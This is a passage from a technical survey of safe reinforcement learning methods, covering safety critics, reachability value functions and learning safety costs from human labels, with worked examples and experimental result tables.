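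The proof also requires that in every state where SAILR would override some action, it would allow another. An experiment with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, shows why. One link of the robot's body had to stay between two heights, and a simple version of SAILR overrode an action if a model predicted that the link would leave a slightly narrower range at the next step. The robot never violated the constraint in training, but its policy was consistently unsafe without the overrides. Wagener and colleagues think the robot probably reached states where every action led to an override. It could not avoid the penalty there, so its best option was to collect reward before the override. Versions that predicted 16 steps ahead produced policies that were safe without overrides.

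In the other task, the small robot earned reward for following a circle of radius 5 at speed but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with CPO and with two methods that use a Lagrange multiplier, one of which also filters actions through a learned safety critic. On both tasks, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training. On the circle task it also earned more reward and was safer after training.

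However, SAILR had more help than its competitors. Each version had a backup policy and either a model of the robot or, in one case, a risk estimate trained on 10 million simulated examples. The researchers generated these examples by starting the robot from points spread evenly over all its states and actions, which is easy in a simulator but hardly possible on a real machine. Half-cheetah runs with the longer lookahead took 24 hours each on 64-core servers.

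For the risk estimates in the main experiments, Wagener and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no indicator cost with one that rises as the robot approaches the unsafe set. With the indicator cost, only the version with an exact model of the small robot was both safe in training and good at the task. When the model assumed half the robot's real mass, violations accumulated during training, and the final policy was less safe and earned less reward. The graded cost prevented most of these violations with the same faulty model. A small error in a predicted position can flip an indicator from 1 to 0, but it changes a graded cost only slightly.

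### The supply of failures

A safety critic without a simulator or prior recordings has to learn from the agent's own failures. A robot that fails once in 1,000 episodes needs about 100,000 episodes to produce 100 failures. If an episode lasts a minute, that takes 69 days of uninterrupted operation, and each failure is a real accident. If the robot learns enough from them to fail only once in 10,000 episodes, the next 100 failures take about a million episodes.

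Training also rarely samples the failures. At 100 steps per episode, one recorded step in 100,000 is a failure. Recovery RL trains its critic on random batches of 1,000 steps, so at this rate only about one batch in a hundred would contain a failure. Sampling failures more often would help, but it would also exaggerate the risk of actions that only sometimes end badly, unless the algorithm corrects for the oversampling.

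A better policy may also fail in new ways. A robot that no longer drives into walls might still slip on a wet floor, and the critic learns little about slipping from the robot's early collisions.

Failures are much easier to collect when they are deliberate. In the recordings for Recovery RL, 2% to 17% of steps contained a violation, more than a thousand times the share in this example. But somebody has to crash the robot, and the recordings cover only the accidents that person thought of. A simulator avoids real crashes but requires an accurate model, and SAILR's experiments with the wrong mass show the problems an inaccurate one can cause.

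### Learning more from each failure

Another remedy is to get more training examples from each failure. Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier to predict whether a state and action will lead to an unsafe state in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*. An ordinary classifier would need examples of both outcomes, but a step from a successful episode isn't proof of safety because the same action in the same state might lead to failure next time.

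Zhang and Guo therefore train the classifier to tell steps that led to failure from a random sample of all steps, without calling the second group safe. If F is the classifier's output, the risk follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid s,a) = \frac{F(s,a)}{1-F(s,a)}$$

Suppose the agent has taken a certain action in a certain state in 100 episodes, and 50 of them failed. This state-action pair appears 50 times among the failures and 100 times among all steps, so F is 50/150 = 1/3 and the risk is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The researchers cap F at 0.5 so that the risk can't exceed 1. The formula gives the right answer only if failures appear in training in proportion to how often they occur.

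The number of examples a failure provides depends on which steps count as leading to it. The paper's definition counts every step of a failed episode, so a failure after 45 steps gives 45 examples. Some of those steps may have been harmless, but the classifier can learn this only if they also appear in successful episodes. The algorithm Zhang and Guo print stores only the last step before the failure, so each failure gives one example and the classifier has to generalise to earlier steps.

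The agent ends an episode when the predicted risk of the next action exceeds 0.9. It also subtracts a multiple of the predicted risk from the reward at every step, so the penalty begins before the failure. If the risk rises evenly from 0 to 1 over an episode that would fail at step 100, the agent stops at about step 90.

Zhang and Guo tested their method on four simulated robots that must not fall over, with three runs of a million steps for each. For a given number of violations, it earned far more reward than two methods that penalise or constrain the cost. It did about as well as the method of Thomas and colleagues, which plans with a learned model of the robot, but was slightly worse on two of the robots because it needed more examples of unsafe states early in training. Zhang and Guo gave none of the methods recordings of earlier failures, so the results do not show how their method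 compares with Recovery RL.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) labels each state with the number of steps the agent took from there to reach an unsafe state. In the four-state chain, a single episode gives state 1 the label 3, state 2 the label 2 and state 3 the label 1. The safety critic needed four passes to propagate the risk back to state 1, but these labels are complete as soon as the episode ends. If an episode contains no failure, all its states get the highest label, which is 80 in the Safety Gym tasks and 40 in the others.

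A neural network, the steps-to-cost model, learns to predict these labels. It outputs a probability for each range of four steps, for example a 20% chance that the agent will reach an unsafe state in one to four steps. The agent receives these probabilities alongside its ordinary observations. It can use any constrained learning algorithm, and the steps-to-cost model never overrides its actions.

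Mani and colleagues designed the model mainly to prevent excessive caution. An agent that is heavily punished for early failures may learn to treat everything as dangerous and stop exploring. In a small grid world where the task was to cross an island without entering the water, an ordinary agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. An agent that could also observe its true distance from the water explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

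In the main experiments, the agents learned the steps-to-cost model from their own failures while learning the task. The table compares CPO with and without the model, averaged over five runs. In the first task, a robot hand turns a pen and must not drop it, and in the second, a car drives through traffic. The Safety Gym tasks had a cost budget of 10 per episode.

| Task | Performance: CPO | Performance: with model | Safety: CPO | Safety: with model |
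|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | reward 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 failures | 4,797 |
| Driving | 9% success | 47% | total cost 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Point Goal | reward 6.25 | 11.63 | cost per 1,000 steps 16.1 | 14.9 |
| Point Button | reward 0.91 | 2.21 | cost per 1,000 steps 16.4 | 15.3 |

With the same amount of training, the agents learned much more of each task and failed less often, though results varied widely between runs. On the pen task, the model reduced failures by 20% to 31% across the four algorithms compared. On Point Goal, the total cost fell by only about 7%. The 20% reduction that Mani and colleagues report there matches the fall in the cost above the budgeted rate.

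Sauté RL did poorly on the pen and driving tasks. Mani and colleagues suggest that this is because its remaining budget doesn't change until the first violation, so the budget gives the agent no warning that one is near. The steps-to-cost model reduced Sauté RL's failures on the pen task from 9,100 to 6,316.

The extra information seems to come from the timing of failures and the variety of the data. When Mani and colleagues gave CPO only the probability of reaching an unsafe state under its current policy, it did no better than before, since CPO already estimates future cost. Training the model on the current policy's episodes to predict the number of steps to an unsafe state helped, and including episodes from earlier policies helped more. But the model's memory has a fixed size and discards the oldest episodes first, so if the agent stops failing, the memory will eventually contain no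 examples of failure.

Failures from one task can also help with another. A model trained on Point Button made learning faster on Point Goal, even when frozen. A model trained from scratch on Point Goal reached a higher final reward than the frozen one because unsafe states are distributed differently in the two tasks. Updating the transferred model on Point Goal gave a similar final reward and brought the cost under control sooner.

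Even the safest of these agents dropped the pen more than 4,600 times. For the comparison, Mani and colleagues allowed one failure in ten episodes. A stricter limit reduced the number of drops, but when they allowed CPO only one failure in a hundred episodes, the hand learned not to move at all.

The model also has difficulty with dangers far ahead. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track can't turn back, but the model rates that position as safe because the end is many steps away.

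## Reachability learning: replacing the label with a distance to the unsafe set

A robot that passes 5 cm from a wall gets the same "safe" label as one that passes 5 m from it. A *signed margin* distinguishes them by giving each state s a number l(s) that is positive outside the unsafe set and negative inside. The sign is the unsafe-state label, and the size shows how far the state is from the unsafe set or how far inside it.

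The margin is easy to compute for simple shapes. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) calculate it from the centres and dimensions of boxes on a map. For a box-shaped obstacle with centre p and side lengths L, one suitable margin is the larger of |x − p_x| − L_x/2 and |y − p_y| − L_y/2. If the box measures 2 m by 1 m and is centred at the origin, the point (3, 0.2) has a margin of 2 m, and the point (0.5, 0.2), inside the box, has a margin of −0.3 m. With several boxes, the overall margin is the smallest of their margins.

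The margin describes only the present and ignores, for example, whether the braking car can still stop. *Reachability* methods therefore learn the worst margin still to come if the agent acts as safely as it can:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0}\, l(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

If V(s) is positive, the agent can stay out of the unsafe set forever. If l(s) is positive but V(s) is negative, the state is unrecoverable.

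Control engineers traditionally find V by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a differential equation, on a grid of states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six. The grid method also requires a model of the system. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) shows how an agent can estimate V from experience instead.

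### The worst margin and the total cost

A CMDP adds up the costs of an episode, while V depends only on its worst moment. Suppose the safety cost at each step is the robot's depth inside the unsafe set, in metres:

| Episode | Total cost | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m inside for 10 steps | 1 | −0.1 m |
| 1 m inside for 1 step | 1 | −1 m |
| 0.1 m inside for 1,000 steps | 100 | −0.1 m |

A budget of 1 treats the first two episodes alike, although one violation is ten times as deep as the other. The worst margin distinguishes between them but treats the first and third episodes alike, so it is a poor measure of harms that build up, such as radiation damage.

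A long safe stretch does not improve the worst margin. If a designer added up the margins instead, 100 steps at 1 m and one step at −2 m would total +98 m, even though the worst margin is −2 m. The nonnegative costs of a CMDP prevent safe steps from offsetting unsafe ones within an episode, but not between episodes.

A sum of costs over time can identify the same states as the worst margin. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a running cost whose accumulated value is negative exactly at the states from which the system reaches a given set.

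### The discounted safety equation

The worst margin from a state occurs either now or later, so V satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\big(l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big)$$

where s' is the state that follows action a. Unfortunately, other functions satisfy this equation too. Take a robot parked 2 m from a hole, which can stay there forever. Its next state is the same state, so the equation reads V = min(2, V). The right answer is 2, but 1 and −5 also fit. A learning algorithm whose initial estimate happens to be −5 would never correct it.

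Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\big(l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big)$$

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. The episode ends at the current state with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the current margin l(s) counts. Otherwise it continues, and the smaller of l(s) and the value of the next state counts. The maximum over actions means the agent picks the action with the safest continuation.

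For the parked robot and γ = 0.9, the equation becomes V = 0.2 + 0.9 × min(2, V), and 2 is the only solution. An initial estimate of −5 moves to 0.2 − 4.5 = −4.3, which reduces the error from 7 to 6.3. In general, each pass over all states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeated passes converge to a single answer. The only change to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, is to replace the usual sum of rewards with this new target.

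The work builds on *A minimum discounted reward Hamilton-Jacobi formulation*, which obtained a contraction by discounting the future margin directly. Ganai and colleagues say that the 2019 equation can converge faster than the earlier one, and that the two become identical if an indicator cost replaces the margin. The target then matches that of Recovery RL's safety critic, except that it assumes the safest next action instead of the current policy's action.

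### Three steps from a ditch

A sledge slides down an icy slope towards a ditch, 2 m per step, and cannot brake. Its margins are 5 m, 3 m and 1 m, and then −1 m in the ditch, where it stays. In the ditch V is −1. One step earlier, with γ = 0.9, it is

$$V(1\text{ m}) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \min(1, -1) = -0.8$$

and a step before that it is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.42.

| Margin | Label | V without discount | V with γ = 0.9 | V with γ = 0.99 |
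|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | safe | −1 | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| 3 m | safe | −1 | −0.42 | −0.94 |
| 1 m | safe | −1 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| −1 m | unsafe | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Now suppose that at 3 m the driver can turn onto a flat spot 2 m from the ditch and stay there. The flat spot has a value of 2, so the value at 3 m becomes 0.3 + 0.9 × min(3, 2) = 2.1. The value at 1 m is still −0.8, because the driver has already passed the turn.

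The top row of the table shows the error that discounting can introduce. Without the turning, the sledge at 5 m is certain to end up in the ditch, but its discounted value with γ = 0.9 is positive. The discounted value can never be lower than the true worst margin, because it mixes in the current margin, which is at least as large. Discounting can therefore make doomed states look safe.

The size of the margin far from the ditch also affects the discounted value. If the designer caps all margins at 1 m, the value at 5 m with γ = 0.9 falls to −0.46, which has the right sign. With that cap, the value turns negative six steps before the ditch for γ = 0.9 and 68 steps before it for γ = 0.99. The cap does not change the sign of the undiscounted value, which depends only on the labels.

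Hsu and colleagues avoid this optimism in tasks where the agent must also reach a target. Their equation treats an episode that ends early as a failure unless the agent is already at the target, so discounting makes the estimate too cautious rather than too optimistic. Both errors vanish as γ approaches 1, but learning slows because the contraction weakens. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that preserves the correct boundary between positive and negative values, and reports close agreement with grid solutions.

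### How well the learned values have held up

Fisac and colleagues compared the results of Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for larger simulated systems, including a lunar lander and a jumping half-cheetah. The half-cheetah had the most state variables, at 18. The grid method can handle at most six, so there was no grid solution for checking the accuracy of the half-cheetah's learned safe set.

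A learned V is thus an estimate, not a proof of safety. Hsu and colleagues treat their learned policy as untrusted and have a supervisor simulate its plan before the robot acts. This restores a safety guarantee but requires a model that can predict the plan's outcome.

Jiang and colleagues use the same kind of discounted equation for emergency collision avoidance and prove that it is a contraction. *λ-Reachability* (2026) uses it for humanoid robots. Such proofs establish convergence only for the exact update, so a neural network that approximates the update can still be wrong in states it has rarely seen.

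Random outcomes cause a different difficulty. Suppose an action leads to a worst margin of 1 m with probability 0.99 and −10 m with probability 0.01. The average is 0.89 m, which looks safe, although one attempt in a hundred ends in a deep violation. One remedy, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, is to assume an opponent that always chooses the most harmful disturbance. Ganai and colleagues warn that this can be far too conservative. They describe an alternative that returns to the indicator cost:

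$$\phi(s) = \max\big(\mathbb{1}(s \text{ unsafe}),\ \min_\pi \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')]\big)$$

This φ is the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the unsafe set, the quantity that Geibel and Wysotzki called risk. The signal is now meaningful as a probability, but it no longer includes information about how near the agent is to the unsafe set.

### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

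Maximising V alone produces an agent that keeps away from danger and does nothing else. Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), which Yu and others proposed in 2022, adds a reward. Let V_h be the deepest violation in an episode, or 0 if there is none, and let F be the *feasible set*, the states from which at least one policy avoids every violation. In Ganai and colleagues' account, RCRL solves

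$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[V_r^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}(s \in F) - V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}(s \notin F)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for every starting state } s \in F$$

where V_r is the expected total reward. From a feasible starting state, the agent earns as much reward as it can without any violation. From an infeasible one, it ignores the reward and keeps the violation as shallow as possible. A drone that can no longer avoid leaving its altitude corridor, for example, will leave it by as little as it can.

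RCRL has no budget because Ganai and colleagues, like Wagner and colleagues, object that a positive budget permits violations and needs tuning. It also replaces the single Lagrange multiplier with one for each feasible starting state. This stops the agent from making up for a dangerous start with a safe one, as CPO did on the double pendulum.

Nobody knows F in advance, so Yu and others estimate it while they train the policy and the multipliers. They use the theory of stochastic approximation to justify learning all three at once. Their largest published task had 112 inputs, mostly from lidar, but the method assumes that actions have predictable outcomes.

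A neural network rarely outputs an exact zero, so in practice checking whether V_h is zero requires a tolerance. A related method by Chen and others, which switches between a task policy and a safety policy to drive a simulated racing car from camera images, uses such a tolerance. With γ = 0.9, a violation 1 m deep and 30 steps ahead has a discounted value of 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.05 would miss it.

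### Smooth costs that add up

Designers can also keep the ordinary sum of costs and replace the indicator with a smoother function. In *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) estimate the discounted total cost from each state under a backup policy and accept a state as safe if the total is below a threshold. The threshold must be low enough to exclude every unsafe state.

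An indicator cost works in principle, but it is flat almost everywhere. If a robot moves from 3 m to 1 m from a wall, the cost stays at 0, so its gradient gives the learner no direction to improve in. A cost that rises as the robot nears the wall does provide one, but Lederer and colleagues warn that such a cost can shrink the region that the method accepts as safe.

For example, suppose the cost rises evenly from 0 at 2 m from an obstacle to 1 on contact, with γ = 0.9. On open ground, a robot that touches an obstacle and is more than 2 m away at the next step has a total cost of 1, so the threshold must be below 1 to reject the collision. A robot in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide can stand there safely forever, but it is only 1 m from the walls, so its cost of 0.5 per step adds up to a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The method therefore rejects the corridor, which it would accept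 with an indicator cost because the total would be 0.

Using the worst margin avoids this problem. In the middle of the corridor the margin is 1 m at every step, and because the margins are not summed, V is also 1 m. A signed margin gives the learner a gradient to follow without penalising it for staying near a wall, but discounting introduces the opposite error.

Lederer and colleagues tested their method on the simulated half-cheetah with a speed limit of 2. They used the speed plus 10 as the cost, which is 12 at the limit and 10 when the robot stands still. Running backwards lowers the cost further, so the backup policy learned to do that. A filter then changed the task policy's actions as little as possible while keeping the predicted cost below a threshold. Raising the threshold led to more violations and more reward. At the highest thresholds, the filter hardly reduced the number of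 violations, but the robot earned much less reward than without the filter. Lederer and colleagues conclude from this that the robot exceeded the limit by less.

They did not run the experiment with an indicator cost, so the experiment does not test their claim about gradients. However, SAILR's better results with a graded cost give the claim some support.

An overly small safe region matters most when a filter overrides the agent. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not reduce the agent's eventual performance if it is permissive enough. A filter that closes off the corridor would not be permissive enough if the best route led through the corridor.

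### Where the margin comes from

A margin requires measuring the distance to the unsafe set at every step, including steps where nothing goes wrong, whereas a label requires only a test for whether something unsafe has happened. A map or a lidar provides the distance to a wall. The level sensor is enough for Geibel and Wysotzki's tank. At a level of 0.6, the nearer limit is 0.75, so the margin is 0.15.

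A robot can't get inside a wall, so its distance to the wall never falls below zero. The designer therefore has to choose a negative value for contact, perhaps one that becomes more negative as impact speed increases. If the robot must also obey a speed limit, taking the smaller of the two margins means comparing metres with metres per second. The choice of units doesn't affect the sign of the undiscounted value, but it determines which danger the agent responds to first. With discounting, it can also change the sign.

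*Learning to be Safe* (2020) argues that hand-specified constraints do not carry over to new environments or robots. This is less of a problem for a distance that the robot measures than for a list of forbidden places on one map.

For many harms no such measure exists. When a car cuts in front of another, sensors can record the gap and the difference in speed, but a 10 m gap that is generous in a traffic jam is rude on a motorway. Offensive text is even harder to measure. Changing one word can turn a polite sentence into an insult, while a long rant may stay offensive after twenty changes, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how close a text is to being offensive. A classifier trained on people's judgements can output a signed score for either case, but the size of that score reflects how the classifier separates its training examples and can't be checked against a physical measurement.

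## RLSF and TraCeS: learning the cost from an evaluator's labels

Some unsafe behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to measure. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Sensors can record how long the car is outside the lane, but the same swerve may be fine at low speed and dangerous at high speed or in bad weather, so no fixed cost and budget suit every case. A person watching the drive can judge whether the swerve was acceptable. When no cost function exists, the agent has to learn one from such judgements.

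### Labelling states, segments or whole episodes

An evaluator can label every state, but this can take hours even when each label is quick. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) reports about 0.1 seconds per label on three simulated tasks where the only danger was an obstacle. The labelling took about three hours on two of the tasks and five on the third, or roughly 108,000 and 180,000 labels. The researchers had already tried to reduce the number of labels by hiding the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the agent, which would otherwise have soon learned to avoid it, and by starting some episodes close to the obstacle. Both measures produce collisions faster, so on a real robot they would save the evaluator time but cause more crashes per hour.

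Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person oversee an agent playing Atari games for four hours, then trained a classifier to imitate the person's interventions. This prevented every catastrophe when the catastrophes were simple. The researchers concluded that harder environments would need an infeasible amount of human labour.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) argues that people find it more natural to answer yes or no than to give a number. Its method collects labels between episodes, so the agent never has to wait for an answer while it acts. It also looks for regions that earlier labels haven't shown to be either safe or unsafe.

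A trajectory label replaces all of an episode's state labels with one. For a 500-step episode, the evaluator makes one decision instead of 500, but still has to watch the episode. If the recording plays at 20 steps per second, that takes 25 seconds. Labelling every state at 0.1 seconds each would take 50 seconds, so the trajectory label only halves the time. If each state takes one second, labelling them all takes over eight minutes, and the trajectory label saves 95% of that. However, the agent learns much less about which steps were at fault.

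### RLSF: copying the label to every step

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) propose Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). They assume that each action in a given state is either safe or unsafe, so the unknown cost is always 0 or 1, and that the designer knows the cost budget. The evaluator watches an episode and then labels each segment of k steps, where k ranges from 1 to the length of the episode. A segment is labelled unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues expect people to apply this rule more consistently than one based on the number of unsafe states or on a general impression.

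If p(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state and action are safe, the probability that a whole segment from step i to step j is safe is

$$P(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t, a_t)$$

Training a neural network to make this product match the labels is difficult because the product of many probabilities is tiny. If an untrained network gives every state a 0.9 probability of being safe, a 500-step episode has a probability of about 10⁻²³. For an episode labelled "unsafe", that prediction is already almost perfect. Changing the estimate for any single state makes no noticeable difference, so the network learns nothing about which state made the episode unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues tried this approach, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

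RLSF instead copies each segment's label to all of its states and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual states. Many of these labels are wrong, but only in one direction. An unsafe state always gets the label "unsafe", because its presence makes the segment unsafe. A harmless state gets "safe" or "unsafe" depending on what else happened in the segment. The best the classifier can do is to predict the share of unsafe labels:

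$$u(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a) + n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}$$

where the two counts are the numbers of times the state and action appeared in unsafe and safe segments. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if this share is above one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a harmless stretch of floor appears in 50 unsafe segments and 950 safe ones. Only 5% of the segments containing it are unsafe, so its cost is 0. A spot inside a hazard appears only in unsafe segments, so its cost is 1. The classifier can separate the two places without individual labels for them because the floor also appears in many safe segments.

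The policy then trains on the inferred cost with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, as it would on a cost from a simulator. Its new episodes go back to the evaluator, and the cycle repeats.

### Harmless states that receive a cost

The counting fails when a harmless state always accompanies a harmful one. For example, if a robot enters a forbidden room every time it crosses the doormat outside, the mat appears only in unsafe segments, and its share is 100% however many episodes the evaluator labels. This is harmless if the mat leads only to that room, and the mat's cost may even serve as an early warning. But if the mat is also on the shortest route to the goal, the robot will avoid that route unnecessarily.

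The robot could clear the mat by crossing it and turning away from the room, but it has little reason to try if it expects a cost there. Chirra and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. The policy visits states whose inferred cost is too low, so the evaluator's labels correct those errors, but it avoids states whose inferred cost is too high and never collects the evidence to correct them. Discarding old feedback makes this worse. When they kept only the last 100,000 steps, about two rounds of data collection, the policy became overly cautious.

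The starting position is a more common case. It appears in every episode, so with whole-episode labels it gets a cost of 1 whenever more than half of the labelled episodes are unsafe. If 600 of the first 1,000 episodes are unsafe, another 1,000 episodes, all safe, would reduce the unsafe share from 60% to 30%, but the agent would first have to learn to act safely while training on the misleading costs.

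In the driving simulator that Chirra and colleagues used, an untrained policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have rejected nearly every long segment. If each step has a 5% chance of being unsafe, for example, only about six in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps contain no unsafe step. Labels on long segments would therefore have made almost everything the car did look unsafe, so the researchers labelled every state in this simulator instead.

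Shorter segments reduce these errors. If a label covers the mat but not the room, it immediately shows that the mat is safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that the expected inferred cost is never lower than the true one, and that the two are guaranteed to match only when each segment is a single step. A policy that keeps the inferred cost within the budget therefore keeps the true cost within it too. This guarantee assumes that the labels cover every state, that the evaluator makes no mistakes, and that the classifier reproduces the shares exactly. All three assumptions may fail when the classifier is a neural network trained on a few thousand episodes.

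The same overestimate makes the agent give up reward. On one task, Chirra and colleagues tried to compensate by adding a constant to the budget, and larger constants gave better results. But the guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, whose size nobody knows in advance.

### Choosing which episodes to show

Early episodes differ greatly from later ones, so the evaluator has to keep labeling during training. RLSF shows the evaluator an episode only if it contains enough novel states, meaning states unlike any in the feedback so far. To check this quickly, it converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and looks up whether the code has occurred before. As the policy stabilizes, fewer episodes qualify, so RLSF requests fewer labels without needing a schedule.

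Chirra and colleagues compared this rule, which selected about 1,950 episodes on average, with methods that had a fixed limit of 2,000. Some of these methods chose episodes at random, and others chose those the classifier was least certain about. The novelty rule did better than all of them. The classifier also made more mistakes on novel episodes, which supports the reasoning behind the rule.

However, a state stops being novel once it has appeared in the feedback, even if it's still unclear from its labels whether it is safe. After the doormat has appeared once, an episode in which the robot crosses it without entering the room would be useful, but it reaches the evaluator only if enough of its other states are new.

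### RLSF compared with a known cost

Chirra and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a script that computed the labels from the simulator's cost. The table compares RLSF with the same PPO-based method trained on the true cost. In the first six tasks, the script gave each whole episode one label, and the budget was zero. For these tasks, "unsafe" is the percentage of steps with a violation. In the last four, the script labelled every state, and "unsafe" is the total cost per episode, with the budget in brackets.

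| Task | Episodes shown | Labels | Reward: true cost | Reward: RLSF | Unsafe: true cost | Unsafe: RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 890 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 1,063 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 647 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 3.9% | 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 4,113 | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 1,925 | 1,705 | 1,409 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
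| Walker2d | 4,170 | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 (40) | 35.1 (40) |
| Car Goal | 3,867 | 3.9 million | 27.4 | 24.3 | 41.7 (40) | 41.3 (40) |
| Point Push | 6,409 | 6.4 million | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 (35) | 30.5 (35) |
| Car Push | 3,368 | 3.4 million | 3.1 | 1.5 | 20.5 (35) | 27.7 (35) |

RLSF earned less reward than the agent trained on the true cost on every task in the table, but the comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because its figures are averages over six runs, while the other agent's come from its best run. On most of the first six tasks, RLSF was about as safe as the other agent or safer, which fits an inferred cost that errs on the side of caution. The exception was Point Circle, where 1.9% of steps were unsafe. That is nine or ten steps in a 500-step episode, although the budget was zero, so the guarantee did not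 hold for the trained network.

The two groups of tasks differ far more in the number of labels than in the number of episodes. In the Circle tasks, the danger is leaving a wide strip of ground, and about a thousand yes-or-no labels were enough. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles for only a few steps out of 1,000, and longer segments led to much larger overestimates of the cost. Point Goal therefore needed shorter segments, which brought the total to 7.9 million labels. At one second per label, a person would need 91 days without a break, not much less than the 116 days for labelling a whole Safety Gym training run.

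The driving tasks, which are closest to the paper's motivating example, also needed a label for every state, between about 290,000 and 620,000 in total. In these tasks, RLSF had about as few violations as the agent with the true cost and far fewer than an agent that only maximised reward. But the script labelled states using speed, position and the distance to other cars, all of which a simulator can measure, so the experiment did not test whether RLSF can learn what makes an overtake feel risky to a passenger.

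Another approach is to skip the cost function and train the agent to imitate the accepted episodes and avoid the rejected ones. Chirra and colleagues tested two such methods and gave them a label for every episode, several times as many labels as RLSF received. On HalfCheetah, one of them broke the speed limit in 59% of its steps, and the other was safe but earned a reward of only 257. Inferring a cost seems to make better use of the labels, probably because it can assign a cost to only a few steps of an episode.

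An inferred cost can also transfer to another agent. Ray and colleagues conjectured that learned costs would transfer well, and Chirra and colleagues tested part of this by moving a cost learned with the Point robot to the four-legged Doggo, without further labels. They excluded the robot's motion sensors from the cost's inputs, so the cost depended only on the surroundings. On the Goal task, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, while a Doggo trained on the true cost earned 1.45 at a cost of 40.9. The result is encouraging, but neither Doggo learned much of the task, and a more capable robot might have reached places where the transferred cost was wrong.

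### TraCeS: a probability that falls step by step

Unlike RLSF, TraCeS (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety) does not require a known budget or a cost that depends only on the current state and action. Low and colleagues assume only that an episode is acceptable up to some point and that a violation cannot be undone. For example, a violation could occur when the total cost exceeds a limit, as when the remaining budget falls below zero in Sauté RL, but in TraCeS the agent can observe neither the costs nor the limit.

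The evaluator labels an episode, or the part of it up to some step, as "not yet violated" or "violated". From these labels, a neural network learns a credit between 0 and 1 for every step. Multiplying the credits gives the predicted probability that no violation has happened so far:

$$P(\text{no violation in steps } 1 \text{ to } T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

where q_t is the credit of step t. A credit of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a low credit means that the step makes a violation much more likely. Because no credit exceeds 1, the probability can never recover, just as a violation cannot be undone. In an episode of five steps, the credits might be as follows.

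| Step | Credit | Probability of no violation so far | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

If the evaluator rejects this episode, training pushes the final 0.18 closer to 0, which it could do by lowering any of the five credits. But if steps like 1, 2, 3 and 5 also occur in accepted episodes, where the product should be close to 1, their credits have to stay high, so training lowers the credit for step 4.

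When two steps always occur together, the labels can't determine each step's credit. Credits of 0.2 and 1 give the same product as 1 and 0.2, and about the same as 0.45 and 0.45. Low and colleagues therefore describe the credits as a useful signal for control and do not claim to recover the true cost. An extra label between the two steps would determine the credit of each.

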